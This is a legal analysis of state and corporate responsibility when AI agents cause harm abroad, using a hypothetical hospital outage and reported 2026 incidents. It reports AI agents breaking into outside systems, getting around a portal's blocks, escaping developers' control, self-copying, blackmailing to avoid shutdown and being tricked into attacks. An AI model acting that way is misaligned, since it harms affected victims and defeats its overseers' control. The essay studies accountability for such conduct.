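In *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence*, Bérénice Boutin reaches the same result by different reasoning. She argues that attribution requires human conduct that helped to cause the breach. An officer who supervises a very fast system may have an override button but no realistic chance to use it. Boutin doubts that this officer's conduct can support attribution, so she looks to the people who decided to deploy the system and set its limits. In the hospital case, these are the commander who activated the agent and whoever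 allowed it to act outside Canada. They are state organs too, so the outage is still attributable to Canada.

Boutin's requirement of a causal link is open to question. Roberto Ago, who drafted much of the law on attribution, wrote in 1970 that attribution has "nothing in common with a link of natural causality". Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Prohibition on the Use of Force*, follows Ago and deals with causation only after attribution. This disagreement has little practical effect when one army both deploys and operates an agent. It could matter when a ministry decides to deploy an agent that a company then operates, because Boutin's approach focuses on the ministry.

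Another theory treats the agent itself as acting for the state. Boutin considers this for future systems so independent that their link to human conduct might be too weak for attribution. Such a system could count as acting on the state's instructions or under its control, as a private person can under Article 8. This would solve the attribution problem, but she is wary because it implies that software is an independent subject, perhaps even a legal person.

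Article 8 also fits accidents poorly, because Canada could say that it gave the agent a lawful instruction to stop an attack and that the agent carried it out unlawfully. Article 7, which Boutin suggests might help, does not extend to private people who merely act on a state's instructions. Treating the agent as an organ, like a soldier, would therefore be better, because an organ's excesses on duty are attributable to the state. But this adds very little, since the commander who deployed the agent is already an organ.

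A government might try to avoid responsibility by making its software a legal person and then blaming it. Haataja concludes that the link between the software and its creators would still be enough to attribute the software's conduct to the state.

Under the remaining theory, Canada would not be responsible, because states act only through people and no human conduct lies behind what a sufficiently autonomous agent does. But somebody in Canada chose to release a system that its operators could not control, and that choice is human conduct. The theory would also most benefit the armies that supervise their agents least.

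A gap in state responsibility is more plausible in an extreme case, where the agent copies itself onto foreign servers, Canada ends the programme, and three years later a copy that has rewritten much of its own code disables the hospital. Portugal could still rely on the original deployment or on Canada's failure to find and shut down the copies, though both are only remotely connected to the harm. Boutin finds no such gap for military AI as it exists.

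### A contractor or hired hackers

If a private company runs the agent and Canadian law empowers the company to defend government networks, the company's conduct is attributable to Canada under Article 5 when it exercises that authority. Haataja discusses a similar example from the second Tallinn Manual, in which a state authorises a company to protect the state's networks by passive means, such as blocking hostile traffic, and the company hacks back instead. The company has exceeded its authority, but the hack-back is still attributable to the state because it was incidental to protecting the networks.

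Haataja's own example is even closer to the hospital case. A company deploys a learning program for a government's cyber operation, and the program does more damage than anyone intended and spreads to other countries. The government is responsible for this unintended harm too. It would not be responsible if the company secretly added a feature that locked people's files and demanded a ransom, since the company would be acting for its own profit.

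Many defence contracts give a company no governmental authority. If the company only maintains the software while an army officer decides when to activate it, Portugal can rely on the officer's decision and doesn't need Article 5. If the company makes that decision itself under an ordinary service contract, Portugal must show that the company acted on Canada's instructions or under Canada's direction or control, as Portugal would have to with hired hackers.

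With hackers, much depends on what Canada told them, and lawyers disagree about how specific a state's instructions must be. Haataja cites James Crawford's view that when instructions are vague or open-ended, the state may be responsible for acts incidental to the task. If a Canadian official told the hackers to stop the attack by any means, the outage in Portugal could well be attributable to Canada. If the official told them to work only on Canadian machines, it probably would not be.

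If Canada ordered the operation, it should be responsible whether the hackers used an autonomous agent or typed the commands themselves. If Canada gave no instructions, Portugal would need to prove that Canada had effective control of the operation. Agents may make that harder to prove, because a few hackers with a capable agent need less money, equipment and planning from a government, which leaves less evidence of its involvement.

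### Sovereignty by accident

Even if the outage is attributed to Canada, it is unlawful only if Canada also broke an obligation to Portugal. The most likely one is the sovereignty rule, which some governments still reject.

The outage could break the rule through its effects on Portuguese territory, whether the government or a private firm owns the computers. The case for a violation would be strong if a hospital had to replace equipment. Schmitt's example is the 2012 attack on the oil company Saudi Aramco, which affected 35,000 computers and forced the company to replace hard drives. But the Tallinn experts disagreed about cases like a two-day outage that leaves the machines intact.

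Portugal might instead argue that the outage interfered with the work of government. Schmitt thinks responding to a pandemic counts as such work. It is more doubtful that running a hospital in normal times does, especially if the hospital is private.

Schmitt argues that a state can violate another's sovereignty through effects it never intended, if they are serious enough. He imagines a state that uses an autonomous program to map a foreign network, intending only to spy, and unexpectedly damages it. Because intent is not an element of the rule, the damage can violate sovereignty even if nobody could have foreseen it.

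Schmitt also discusses a case much like the Portuguese hospital's, in which a lawful response to one state's cyberattack spills over into a third state. If the responding state should have known this would happen, it has no excuse. If it reasonably believed it wouldn't, some lawyers might excuse the mistake, because human rights law and the law of war sometimes excuse honest and reasonable errors. Schmitt would not, because a state owes reparation only for a wrongful act, so excusing the mistake would leave the victim to bear the loss. He thinks that the less control a state has over an operation, the more sense it makes for that state to bear the risk.

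This is a fair way to decide who bears the losses from accidents, but Schmitt cites little state practice to support it. He predicts that governments will reject the excuse as AI becomes common in cyber operations, but cites none that has. Van Benthem's EJIL: Talk! post, written six years later, treats the role of intent as an open question.

Unlawful intervention is easier to rule out. It requires coercion, which Schmitt considers to imply intent, and Canada was not trying to make Portugal do anything. Buchan quotes another scholar, Christian Henderson, who calls unintentional coercion "something of a misnomer".

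Whether an operation counts as intervention can therefore depend on its motive, even when the effects are identical. Schmitt gives the example of a ransomware attack on a country's only international port. The attack is intervention if a state is using it to force the country to send its trade through that state's ports, but not if the attackers only want money.

If Britain had deployed the agent, Portugal would have a weaker case, because Britain rejects the sovereignty rule and could correctly say that it had not tried to coerce anyone. Portugal would have to argue that Britain had used force, unless Portugal could rely on a more specialised rule.

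### Can a state use force by mistake?

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter bans the use of force between states. Physical harm to people can count as force, and Buchan reports that a growing number of governments would also count a serious enough loss of computer function. He would exclude minor harm. Suppose that several patients die because of the delays.

Most commentators believe a state breaks the ban only if it acts intentionally, but they can mean several things by this. On the narrowest view, the state must have meant to hit the target that was hit. On the view that Buchan finds most common, it must have meant to use force against the country that was hit. Canada would not be responsible on either view, because it did not mean to harm anyone in Portugal. On the broadest view, intending to use force against anybody is enough. Canada would then be responsible if it had planned to destroy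 equipment in Brazil, but not if it had only planned to block hostile traffic.

Supporters of an intent requirement argue partly from history. The Charter's ban on the use of force succeeded the Kellogg-Briand Pact of 1928, in which states renounced war "as an instrument of national policy", and states adopt policies deliberately. They add that a threat of force, which the same article bans, requires intent. Buchan replies that the Charter's wording is broader than the Pact's, and that threatening force and using it are different acts even though one article covers both.

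The main precedent is the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in May 1999, during NATO's campaign against Yugoslavia. The American pilots had outdated maps, and their bombs killed several Chinese citizens. China protested that the attack violated its sovereignty and diplomatic law but did not specifically accuse the United States of breaking the ban on the use of force. Many commentators infer that China saw no such breach because the United States had not intended to attack China.

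Buchan reads the Security Council debate differently. China called the bombing a transgression of international law "whether deliberate or not", and Russia and Iraq said it violated the UN Charter. His reading is possible, but these governments did not cite Article 2(4). Russia and China also regarded the whole NATO campaign as unlawful, so it is hard to tell how much of their language was about the embassy.

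Two court cases do not settle the matter either. After the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, Iran argued that even if the ship's crew had misidentified the plane, the mistake was grossly negligent and no excuse. When Cameroon accused Nigeria of using force in a disputed border area, Nigeria pleaded an "honest belief" that the land was its own, or at least a reasonable mistake. The International Court of Justice decided who owned the land and found it unnecessary to rule on the use of force.

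Buchan has better evidence in the national positions on cyber operations, none of which, he finds, makes intent or negligence a condition of the ban. Australia and New Zealand consider effects that are "intended or reasonably expected", and the African Union also refers to expected effects. A government could leave out intent because it had not thought about accidents. But the words "or reasonably expected" would be unnecessary if only intended effects counted, so Buchan's reading is more convincing for those two governments.

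### Unforeseen and unforeseeable

Buchan would hold a state responsible only for harm it caused, and he divides causation into two parts. Factual causation means the harm would not have happened without the state's conduct. This is easy to show in the hospital case, because the network would have kept running if Canada had not deployed the agent. Legal causation limits responsibility to consequences closely enough connected to the conduct.

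Governments and courts have used several tests for that connection. Norway considers how directly the operation led to the harm. The United States says the operation must "proximately result in" the harm. Buchan thinks a test of directness would exclude too much and proximity is too vague. He prefers to ask whether a reasonable state would have foreseen the harm. If an outage forces an ambulance to go to a more distant hospital and the patient dies as a result, the death is an indirect but quite foreseeable result of the outage. *Artificial Intelligence Causation and State Responsibility in Cyberspace* (internationallaw.blog, 2026) similarly describes international law as relying more on effects, causation and foreseeability.

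Under this test, it isn't enough for Canada to say that nobody foresaw the outage. If the army had never checked whether the agent would stay within the attackers' network, Buchan would treat almost any resulting harm as foreseeable. The answer could be different if the army had tested the agent thoroughly and earlier deployments had gone well.

Foreseeability is also a stricter standard than negligence. Buchan imagines a state that plants a program in a sealed-off nuclear facility and takes reasonable steps to keep it there, until a technician accidentally releases it onto the internet. Despite its care, the state is responsible for the harm abroad, because such programs can be expected to escape. By contrast, a state whose surveillance drone crashes in a freak storm, despite a forecast of good weather, has not used force.

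Critics of foreseeability say that almost anything can be foreseen, which would make liability nearly unlimited. Buchan answers that the standard of a reasonable state limits it. This reply is weaker for AI agents than for drones, because every government knows that an agent may do something unexpected. If that general knowledge were enough, Canada would be liable for every accident its agent caused. But if Portugal had to show that Canada should have foreseen the failure of a hospital network in particular, Canada would almost always escape liability. A workable test has to be somewhere in between, perhaps whether Canada should have foreseen that the agent would disable computers unconnected with the attack.

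Buchan discusses a program that a state sends to copy data but that starts deleting data or shutting down networks on its own. He thought the technology had not yet reached that stage, but the incidents van Benthem lists from 2026 include agents that broke into outside systems without instructions. A government that deploys a capable agent now will therefore struggle to argue that it could not have expected the agent to go beyond its task.

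Hackers might also trick the agent into attacking the hospital. Buchan would still hold Canada responsible if it should have expected the trick, for example because someone had fooled the same agent before. A highly sophisticated or unprecedented trick could break the chain of causation, and Portugal would then have to pursue whoever was behind it.

### Could Canada excuse the breach?

A state that has broken a rule may still have a defence, which lawyers call a circumstance precluding wrongfulness. The most obvious one for an accident is force majeure, under Article 23 of the articles on state responsibility. It applies when an irresistible force or an unforeseen event, beyond the state's control, makes it materially impossible to meet the obligation. The International Law Commission's commentary gives the example of bad weather that drives a state's aircraft into another country's airspace.

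Force majeure is a poor fit, even though the outage was unforeseen. Canada could have met its obligation by limiting the agent to Canada's own networks. Article 23 also denies the defence to a state that helped to create the situation or accepted the risk of it, and an army that lets an agent act abroad without approval for each step has arguably done both. The defence would be more plausible if a solar storm, for example, had corrupted the agent's memory.

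Canada might instead call its action a countermeasure against Brazil. Schmitt sees no reason why an autonomous system could not carry one out. But if the attackers were ordinary criminals, Canada would first have to show that Brazil had itself broken a duty, such as due diligence. Even a valid countermeasure would excuse only the harm to Brazil, since Portugal had done nothing wrong. A self-defence claim would fail for much the same reason, and self-defence also requires an armed attack.

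Necessity is a more promising defence, because it can excuse harm to an innocent state even when nobody knows who the attacker is. The action must be the only way to protect an essential interest from grave and imminent danger, and it must not seriously harm an essential interest of the other state. Schmitt thinks this makes some accidental spill-over easier to excuse. If the attack threatened Canada's air traffic control and the agent's response interrupted one Portuguese clinic's appointments for an hour, Canada could have a defence. It probably has none for shutting down hospitals for two days.

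### What Portugal could claim

If Canada is responsible, it must stop the wrongful conduct, offer assurances against a repeat where appropriate, and make full reparation for the injury. Boutin considers the first two duties especially useful for AI. Canada may have to disable the agent or restrict what it can do, and Portugal will want to know what went wrong. The army may resist telling Portugal, because an honest explanation could expose how it defends its networks.

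Compensation requires a further causal link between the breach and each loss. In the *Bosnian Genocide* case, the International Court of Justice required a "sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus". The cost of restoring the hospital's systems should meet this standard easily. The cost of cancelled operations probably would too, but Portugal might need medical evidence to show that a patient would have survived without the delay. Canada could argue that the hackers' own malware had already reached the hospital and would have shut it down anyway. Buchan points out that the usual test of factual causation does not work when either of two causes would have been enough to produce the harm.

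If another state had tricked the agent into attacking the hospital, both states might be responsible. Portugal could then claim against either but could not recover more than it had lost.

If the accident broke no rule, Canada would owe nothing under the law of state responsibility. Some lawyers would prefer strict liability, under which a state pays for the harm from a dangerous activity even if the activity is lawful and the state took care. Boutin says states would have to adopt new rules to apply this to military AI. A government can also pay without admitting a breach, as the United States did when it paid China $28 million for the damage to the Chinese embassy in Belgrade.

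Boutin also argues that a state can be responsible before an agent does any harm, if the state develops or buys a system that cannot comply with the state's obligations. She relies mainly on duties under the law of war and human rights law, which are less help to Portugal in peacetime. Canada's human rights obligations mostly concern people within its jurisdiction, and it is doubtful that patients in Portuguese hospitals are.

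### Settled and unsettled answers

Experts agree more about attribution than about accidents.

| Question | Answer most experts share | What they dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Is the army's agent attributable to the state? | Yes, even if its behaviour was a surprise | Whether attribution needs a causal link to human conduct, and what would happen with far more independent systems |
| What if a contractor or hackers run it? | The ordinary articles apply, whatever tool they use | How specific the state's instructions must be |
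| Can an accident violate sovereignty? | The effects matter more than the technology | Whether sovereignty is a rule, how serious the effects must be, and whether a reasonable mistake is an excuse |
| Can an accident be unlawful intervention? | No, because coercion requires intent | What counts as coercion |
| Can an accident be a use of force? | The state must at least have caused the harm | Whether intent is required and, if not, how much the state had to foresee |

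The disputes in the right-hand column would exist without AI. Lawyers disagree, for example, about the bombing of the embassy in Belgrade, which involved an old map and no AI agent. But agents will make accidents of this kind more common. Governments have so far had little reason to state their views, because the incidents van Benthem lists all involved companies' agents.

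## When a private company's AI agent does harm abroad

In May 2026, OpenAI's agents began editing DseWiki, a German wiki about programming. *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that they made more than 15,000 edits and appear to have coordinated with one another. *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (Reuters, 2026) reports that they turned the site into a bulletin board for other AI agents. Nobody caught them until late August, and researchers published their findings on 4 September.

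On 18 June, another OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website. Anthony Albanese said in *Press conference* (Prime Minister of Australia, 2026) that the agent had been researching public spending on medicines. A statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, blocked the agent, but the agent got around the blocks, opened public and non-public files and wrote data to the server. OpenAI later told the government it had found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records, deleted data or kept its access.

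OpenAI says it discovered the break-in on 11 August, 54 days after it happened. *When AI Agents Break In, Governments Shouldn't Be Stuck With the Cleanup* (Stone, 2026) recounts that the company took another 30 days to tell Australia, and did so by emailing a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026), which draws on emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament, reports that staff first saw the email the next afternoon. The Prime Minister's office did not hear about the break-in until nine days after the email arrived.

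The attack on Hugging Face in July came to light faster because the victim noticed it. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had suffered an unusually automated attack, and OpenAI revealed on 21 July that its models were responsible. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) describes the breach as serious but its immediate consequences as limited. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* calls it the most severe activity of this kind the company has found.

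Van Benthem writes on EJIL: Talk! that Anthropic's Claude also hacked three companies during training, and that Anthropic reported a fourth incident, involving an early version of the model, on 9 September. On 9 October the company disclosed further unintended actions by Claude on real websites, some of them run by American government agencies. In one case from July, Claude sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, and Anthropic took about two months to detect and report it. Anthropic called the overall impact minimal.

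Only the German and Australian incidents clearly crossed a border. OpenAI and Hugging Face are both American, as are the Philadelphia police, and it is unclear where some of Claude's other targets were. Neither cross-border incident became a dispute between governments. Van Benthem wrote in early October that the incidents had so far involved companies, or companies and governments, but not relations between states.

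In his opening statement on 24 September, Albanese called the incident "obviously unacceptable". He set up a taskforce, asked for advice on whether anyone had committed an offence, and said the incident would inform his government's planned law on AI standards. The statement did not mention international law or blame the United States. Five days later, he described OpenAI as constructive and open, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026).

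Australia's alliance with the United States probably influenced this response. Cory Alpert, a former White House official, argues in the Lowy Institute's *Hostile acts without intent* that if the agent had belonged to a Russian or Chinese company, Australia would have assumed that an adversary had deliberately hacked it.

### Why the Medicare breach was not an American act

Australia could hold the United States directly responsible only if one of the International Law Commission's articles on attribution applied, and on the known facts none does.

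OpenAI is a private company, not an organ of the American state, so Article 4 does not apply. It would apply if an American agency had been running the agent, even on a model rented from OpenAI.

Article 5 does not apply because OpenAI was not exercising governmental authority when it trained and tested a model. If American law had empowered the company to defend federal networks, and its agent had broken into the Medicare portal while chasing hackers, the breach would probably be attributable to the United States, even if the agent had exceeded its instructions. Article 7, on excesses of authority, covers only state organs and bodies with governmental powers, so the agent in the real case is not comparable to a soldier who disobeys orders.

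Under Article 8, Australia would have to show that the United States instructed, directed or controlled the intrusion. Alpert sees no suggestion that either the US government or OpenAI ordered it. The government has considerable influence over American AI companies, but that does not amount to effective control of a particular intrusion.

A government official's request could make a break-in by a company's AI agent attributable to the state. Suppose an American trade official had asked OpenAI to find out, by any means necessary, the confidential prices that Australia pays for medicines. That would be close to an instruction to break in, so attribution to the United States would be plausible. If the official had asked only for published figures, the instruction would have been lawful, and the break-in would probably not be attributable.

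The United States could also become responsible under Article 11 by adopting the breach as its own afterwards, as Iran did with the occupation of the American embassy. Publicly defending OpenAI would not be enough. Australia would have a case if a federal agency had taken the non-public files, announced that it would keep them and told the company to collect more.

Even then, Australia would have to identify a rule the United States had broken. The agent read files and left a small test file on the server. Spying is not generally unlawful in itself, and the Tallinn experts were divided on intrusions that cause no damage. Publishing health statistics is a government function, but nothing suggests the agent stopped Services Australia from doing it.

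### Too little harm for due diligence

Australia could instead complain that the United States had failed to supervise OpenAI. The United States denies that due diligence is a binding duty in cyberspace. The size of the harm is a more basic obstacle, because the Tallinn Manual's due diligence rule covers only serious harm that affects another state's rights.

The breach made work for Australian officials, who had to check what the agent had done and brought in the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency. Stone asked how much staff time the response had taken and what other work it had delayed, but nobody could tell him. Several governments would probably count this as inconvenience and minor disruption. The German incident is an even weaker case. More than 15,000 unwanted edits are a real nuisance to the people who run a wiki, but it is hard to say which of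 Germany's rights they affected.

So even if the duty of due diligence is binding, the United States probably did not breach it in either case. A more harmful accident would be a better test of the law. Suppose that on 18 June the agent had instead disabled the system through which Medicare pays doctors, and that clinics had gone unpaid for two weeks. The harm would probably be serious enough, and paying for health care is a function of government. The dispute would then be over what the United States knew, or should have known, on that date.

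### What Washington could have known

On 18 June, nobody had noticed the edits to the German wiki, and the attack on Hugging Face had not yet happened. Observers told Booth that the Hugging Face attack was the first real case of an AI system escaping its developers' control. The American government therefore had no published incident of this kind to learn from at that point.

Earlier warnings were more general. In Just Security, Talita Dias mentions a test in which one of Anthropic's models resorted to blackmail to avoid a shutdown, and a public appeal in which more than 300 experts expressed particular concern about agents that can act in the world. But a government that had read about the blackmail test would not know from it that an agent looking up medicine prices may break into a foreign server. eNCA reports that even the developers had not anticipated that models under test would leave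 their confined environment.

According to a *New York Times* report that Stone cites, some OpenAI employees complained months before the Hugging Face attack that the company was not monitoring its tests properly, and it ignored them. If the report is right, it would help a victim sue OpenAI, but it would help much less with a claim against the United States, because a state does not automatically know what a company's employees tell their managers. The *Corfu Channel* judges likewise refused to presume that a state knew of an act merely because it controlled the territory where the act took place.

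If a similar accident happened in 2027, the home state of a leading developer could no longer plausibly claim to be unaware that an agent under test might break into a foreign computer. OpenAI has described how an internal-only model with fewer safeguards than its public products got into a government server, so regulators know fairly precisely where to look. Its agents also tried to get into American government websites, so the US government has learned about the problem as a victim.

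But this is constructive knowledge of a risk, and the Tallinn experts tied the duty to knowledge of a specific operation. That rule works for hackers, whose plans the police can discover, but it works badly for accidents. Nobody at OpenAI was planning to break into the Medicare portal, so on this reading the United States' duty could not have begun until the agent was already inside.

The environmental cases, such as *Pulp Mills*, fit better because they require states to look for risks before harm occurs. An AI company is much more like a mill than a hacker, because the government knows who runs it and can inspect it, and the company chooses when to start a dangerous test. Among the published positions on cyber operations, Ireland's comes closest to this view, since it accepts a duty to take preventive steps against an identifiable risk.

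On that reading, the duty begins once a state has good reason to think that a kind of testing on its territory can cause serious harm abroad. For the United States, that was some time between July and September 2026. This is a defensible interpretation of existing law, and probably the best one. But it relies on cases about rivers and the atmosphere, and an American government lawyer could reasonably reject it.

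### Tests, warnings, licences and shutdowns

A state has to take only feasible measures. Dias's list of what governments and companies should do starts with rigorous testing before and after an agent's release. That would have done little for Australia, because OpenAI never released the model in question and the break-in happened during its internal training and evaluation. A useful rule would have to cover how companies contain and monitor their models while testing them.

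The companies' own reactions are good evidence that a government could require precautions without asking for anything technically new. After its incidents, Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. OpenAI paused some work with its most capable models while it checked its controls, as Stone reports. The United States could still object that a voluntary pause by one company is less of a burden than a years-long pause across the whole industry.

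Requiring companies to report incidents is easier. If American law had required OpenAI to telephone the victim within three days of discovering a break-in, Australia would have known 27 days sooner. But OpenAI took 54 days to notice the break-in, and found it only through a retrospective review of what it called "billions" of training and evaluation runs. A duty to report is therefore of limited use unless companies must also look for incidents.

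Reporting also has better support in older law than the other measures, because Albania's fault in 1946 was failing to warn. Australia would have had a much stronger complaint if OpenAI had told an American agency about the breach in August and the agency had kept quiet for a month while the portal stayed vulnerable, though nothing suggests that this happened.

Governments have started to set up contacts for such warnings. In September 2026, after a summit with China, the United States announced an AI dialogue between the two countries and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios. Alpert worries that in a crisis a government with only minutes to decide may mistake an accident for an attack. A quick message that a company has lost control of its agent could prevent that, if the other side believes it. But two governments can agree to warn each other out of self-interest, so the channel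 is weak evidence that either thinks the law requires such warnings. It also doesn't cover other countries, such as Australia or Germany.

The most far-reaching measure would be licensing, in which a state forbids companies to connect their most capable agents to the internet without a permit. This is practical where only a few companies build such models, but it would be hard to argue that existing law requires it. Governments that accept due diligence in cyberspace give examples such as emergency response teams and laws against cybercrime, which are very different from licences for software developers.

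An order to shut down an agent helps only while the agent is still doing harm. The agents on the German wiki were active for weeks, and an order could have stopped them if anyone had been watching. According to the Australian documents, the Medicare breach happened between about four and five in the morning, and there was nothing left to shut down by the time anyone knew about it.

### Three countries and one agent

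OpenAI both developed and operated the agent that broke into the Medicare portal, so Australia's complaint would naturally go to the United States. But many agents will have their developer, operator and servers in different countries. In the earlier example, a customer in Singapore runs an American model on servers in Ireland. Suppose the customer asks the agent for shipping prices, and the agent breaks into Kenya's customs system and disables it, causing goods to pile up in Mombasa for a week.

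Under the Tallinn rule, a state's duty depends on whether the operation used its territory or infrastructure. The operation certainly used Ireland's territory and probably used Singapore's, because the customer set the agent its task from there. The American connection is the least certain. If the customer reaches the model through the developer's own service, the developer is still involved in everything the agent does. If the customer runs a downloaded copy, the only connection to the United States is that a company there built the model months earlier. The United States may therefore have the weakest duty under the rule, even though it could have done the most to prevent the harm.

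Dias states the duty more broadly than the Tallinn text does. Her version covers agents that companies develop in a state's territory, so the duty also applies to the developer's state. This makes practical sense because only whoever trains the model can repair a fault in it.

Kenya can complain to more than one state, because each is responsible for its own omissions, but it must show what each state knew. Ireland and Singapore probably did not know about the agent until Kenya warned them, so their duty to act would begin then.

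For the United States, the important evidence would be the model's earlier behavior elsewhere. If the developer had already reported three similar break-ins by the same model and the government had done nothing, Kenya could argue that the fourth was foreseeable. The American government would have a good answer to that argument if this was the model's first break-in.

In practice, each government may wait for the others to act, as Patrick feared would happen with botnets. Only Ireland can stop the agent within the hour, and only the United States can make the developer fix the fault for every other customer. Ireland meets its duty of due diligence if an official promptly disconnects the servers, even if the customer moves the agent to another country the next day.

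### When an outsider misuses the model

Suppose now that the agent works as intended, but a criminal has rented it to paralyse Kenya's customs and demand a ransom. Dias writes that the duty of due diligence applies whether malfunction or misuse causes the harm, but Kenya's claim would be quite different from one over a malfunction.

A deliberate attack would in some ways be an easier case. The Tallinn experts wrote their rule with hackers in mind, and a state that deliberately shut down another's customs system would clearly be breaking the law, at least if sovereignty is a binding rule. There is also a plan to discover, and a developer whose customers use the model through its own service may see the misuse and report it, as Anthropic did in 2025 when it caught hackers using Claude for espionage. Once the developer tells its government about a particular attack in progress, that government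 has the knowledge that even the narrow reading of the duty requires.

The measures that count as feasible also change. A home state would have to consider whether developers check who their customers are, watch for suspicious use and close accounts quickly, while how they contain their tests would hardly matter. These customer controls fail if the criminal runs a downloaded copy, because the developer cannot see what the copy does. The host's state and the criminal's own state then have to take most of the preventive measures.

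In response to Kenya's claim, the United States can also argue that the criminal caused the harm and would have used another company's model if this one had refused. That does not excuse a failure to act on a clear warning, but it makes it harder for Kenya to prove that the failure caused its losses. Kenya has a better claim against the state where the criminal lives, since that state can make an arrest.

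### Enough law, or too vague to follow?

Dias makes the most direct case that existing law already covers much of the harm AI agents do abroad. She points out that governments have negotiated general rules for decades and have used them to deal with war, famine and climate change. These rules apply to AI without mentioning it. For example, a state may not use an AI agent to violate another state's sovereignty or to interfere in its affairs by coercion. Voluntary UN norms on information technology also apply, because an agent that acts online is part of the environment they cover.

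Dias also relies on human rights treaties, which require states not only to refrain from harming people but also to protect them from harm by private companies. This helps because a privacy claim does not depend on whether another state's sovereignty was violated. If the agent in Australia had copied patients' records, the patients' right to privacy would have been at stake whatever one thinks of the sovereignty rule. But Dias says only that a state's duties under these treaties "arguably" extend abroad.

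Her account of due diligence goes further than the Tallinn rule because she describes a duty to prevent harm to private companies and individuals in other countries, not only to other states. If that were settled law, the duty would at least cover the owners of the German wiki. But the governments that accept due diligence in cyberspace mostly describe it as a duty to protect the rights of states.

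Dias acknowledges that no central body enforces international law, that the UN Security Council is often paralysed, and that companies' human rights commitments are voluntary. She accepts that accountability "is not a given". The Partnership on AI, for which she wrote on the subject, lists unclear liability and conflicting national laws as further gaps. Dias wants the United Nations to appoint an expert on AI and human rights to clarify how existing rules apply to agents, which suggests that the rules are not clear enough yet.

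Someone who thinks the law is too uncertain to guide anyone would start from that last point. An official in Washington who wants to comply might ask whether her government must regulate how OpenAI tests its models. The answer depends on whether due diligence binds states in cyberspace, whether it begins before anyone knows of a specific attack, whether the duty covers accidents, and how serious the harm must be. Governments disagree about most of these points and have said almost nothing about the rest. She cannot tell from the phrase "feasible measures" whether an agent under test may use the internet. A company's engineers would get even less guidance from it, since the duty does not bind them.

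This objection is strong for prevention but weaker for what happens after an incident. No government could learn from existing law how to run a safe test, and a claim that the United States broke the law by failing to require one in June 2026 would have almost no basis in existing law. But a state that receives a credible warning of serious harm from its territory should act on it, and even the United States accepts that it must. A state that knows of a danger to another state should also tell that state.

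Most of the damage to victims may be done before any warning. Stone argues that disclosure must become a legal duty, and the Australian case supports him. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI accepts that it should have handled its response better. It had an office in the country, lobbyists under contract and ministers' telephone numbers, yet it used a public inbox. No rule of international law required OpenAI to do otherwise, and a general duty on the American government would hardly have changed that without a national law to implement it.

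### Suing the company

Most victims will look to national law. Hugging Face reported the attack to the police before it knew who was behind it, and the Australian government asked whether the Australian Federal Police should investigate. Prosecutors may struggle because offences of unauthorised access usually require that somebody intended the access or knew about it, and OpenAI's staff appear to have learned of the breach almost two months afterwards.

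A civil claim is more promising. The victim can argue that the company ran its tests carelessly, and, as Calo said, foreseeability is getting easier to prove. Chesterman (2026), in *They can book trips and manage work projects*, thinks the law can deal with many of the mistakes agents make. He sees harder problems where delegating a task turns into losing control of the agent, and the Medicare breach was such a case.

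Weil (2026), in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, proposes three changes to hold AI companies responsible for what their systems do. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, finds essential gaps in liability, especially for the developers of models. A developer can be hard to hold liable when another business has turned its model into an agent and a customer has given the agent its task, because each party can blame the others. The victim also needs evidence, and Stone observes that AI companies hold almost all of it.

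Small losses are another problem, because a lawyer may cost a wiki's owners more than a few weeks of clearing up after an agent. At the other extreme, an agent that disabled a country's hospitals could cause more damage than its developer could pay for. The injured state would then have a strong reason to seek compensation from the developer's government as well.

Victims abroad must also find a court that will hear them and a way to enforce its judgment. Australia is well placed to do this. OpenAI has roughly 75 staff there, according to a commercial directory that Stone cites, and wants to keep doing business with the government. White reports in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* that the company's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised in person to members of parliament. A poorer country where OpenAI has no staff or property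 would have much less leverage. It might have to sue in the United States, under American law, for damage to computers in its own territory.
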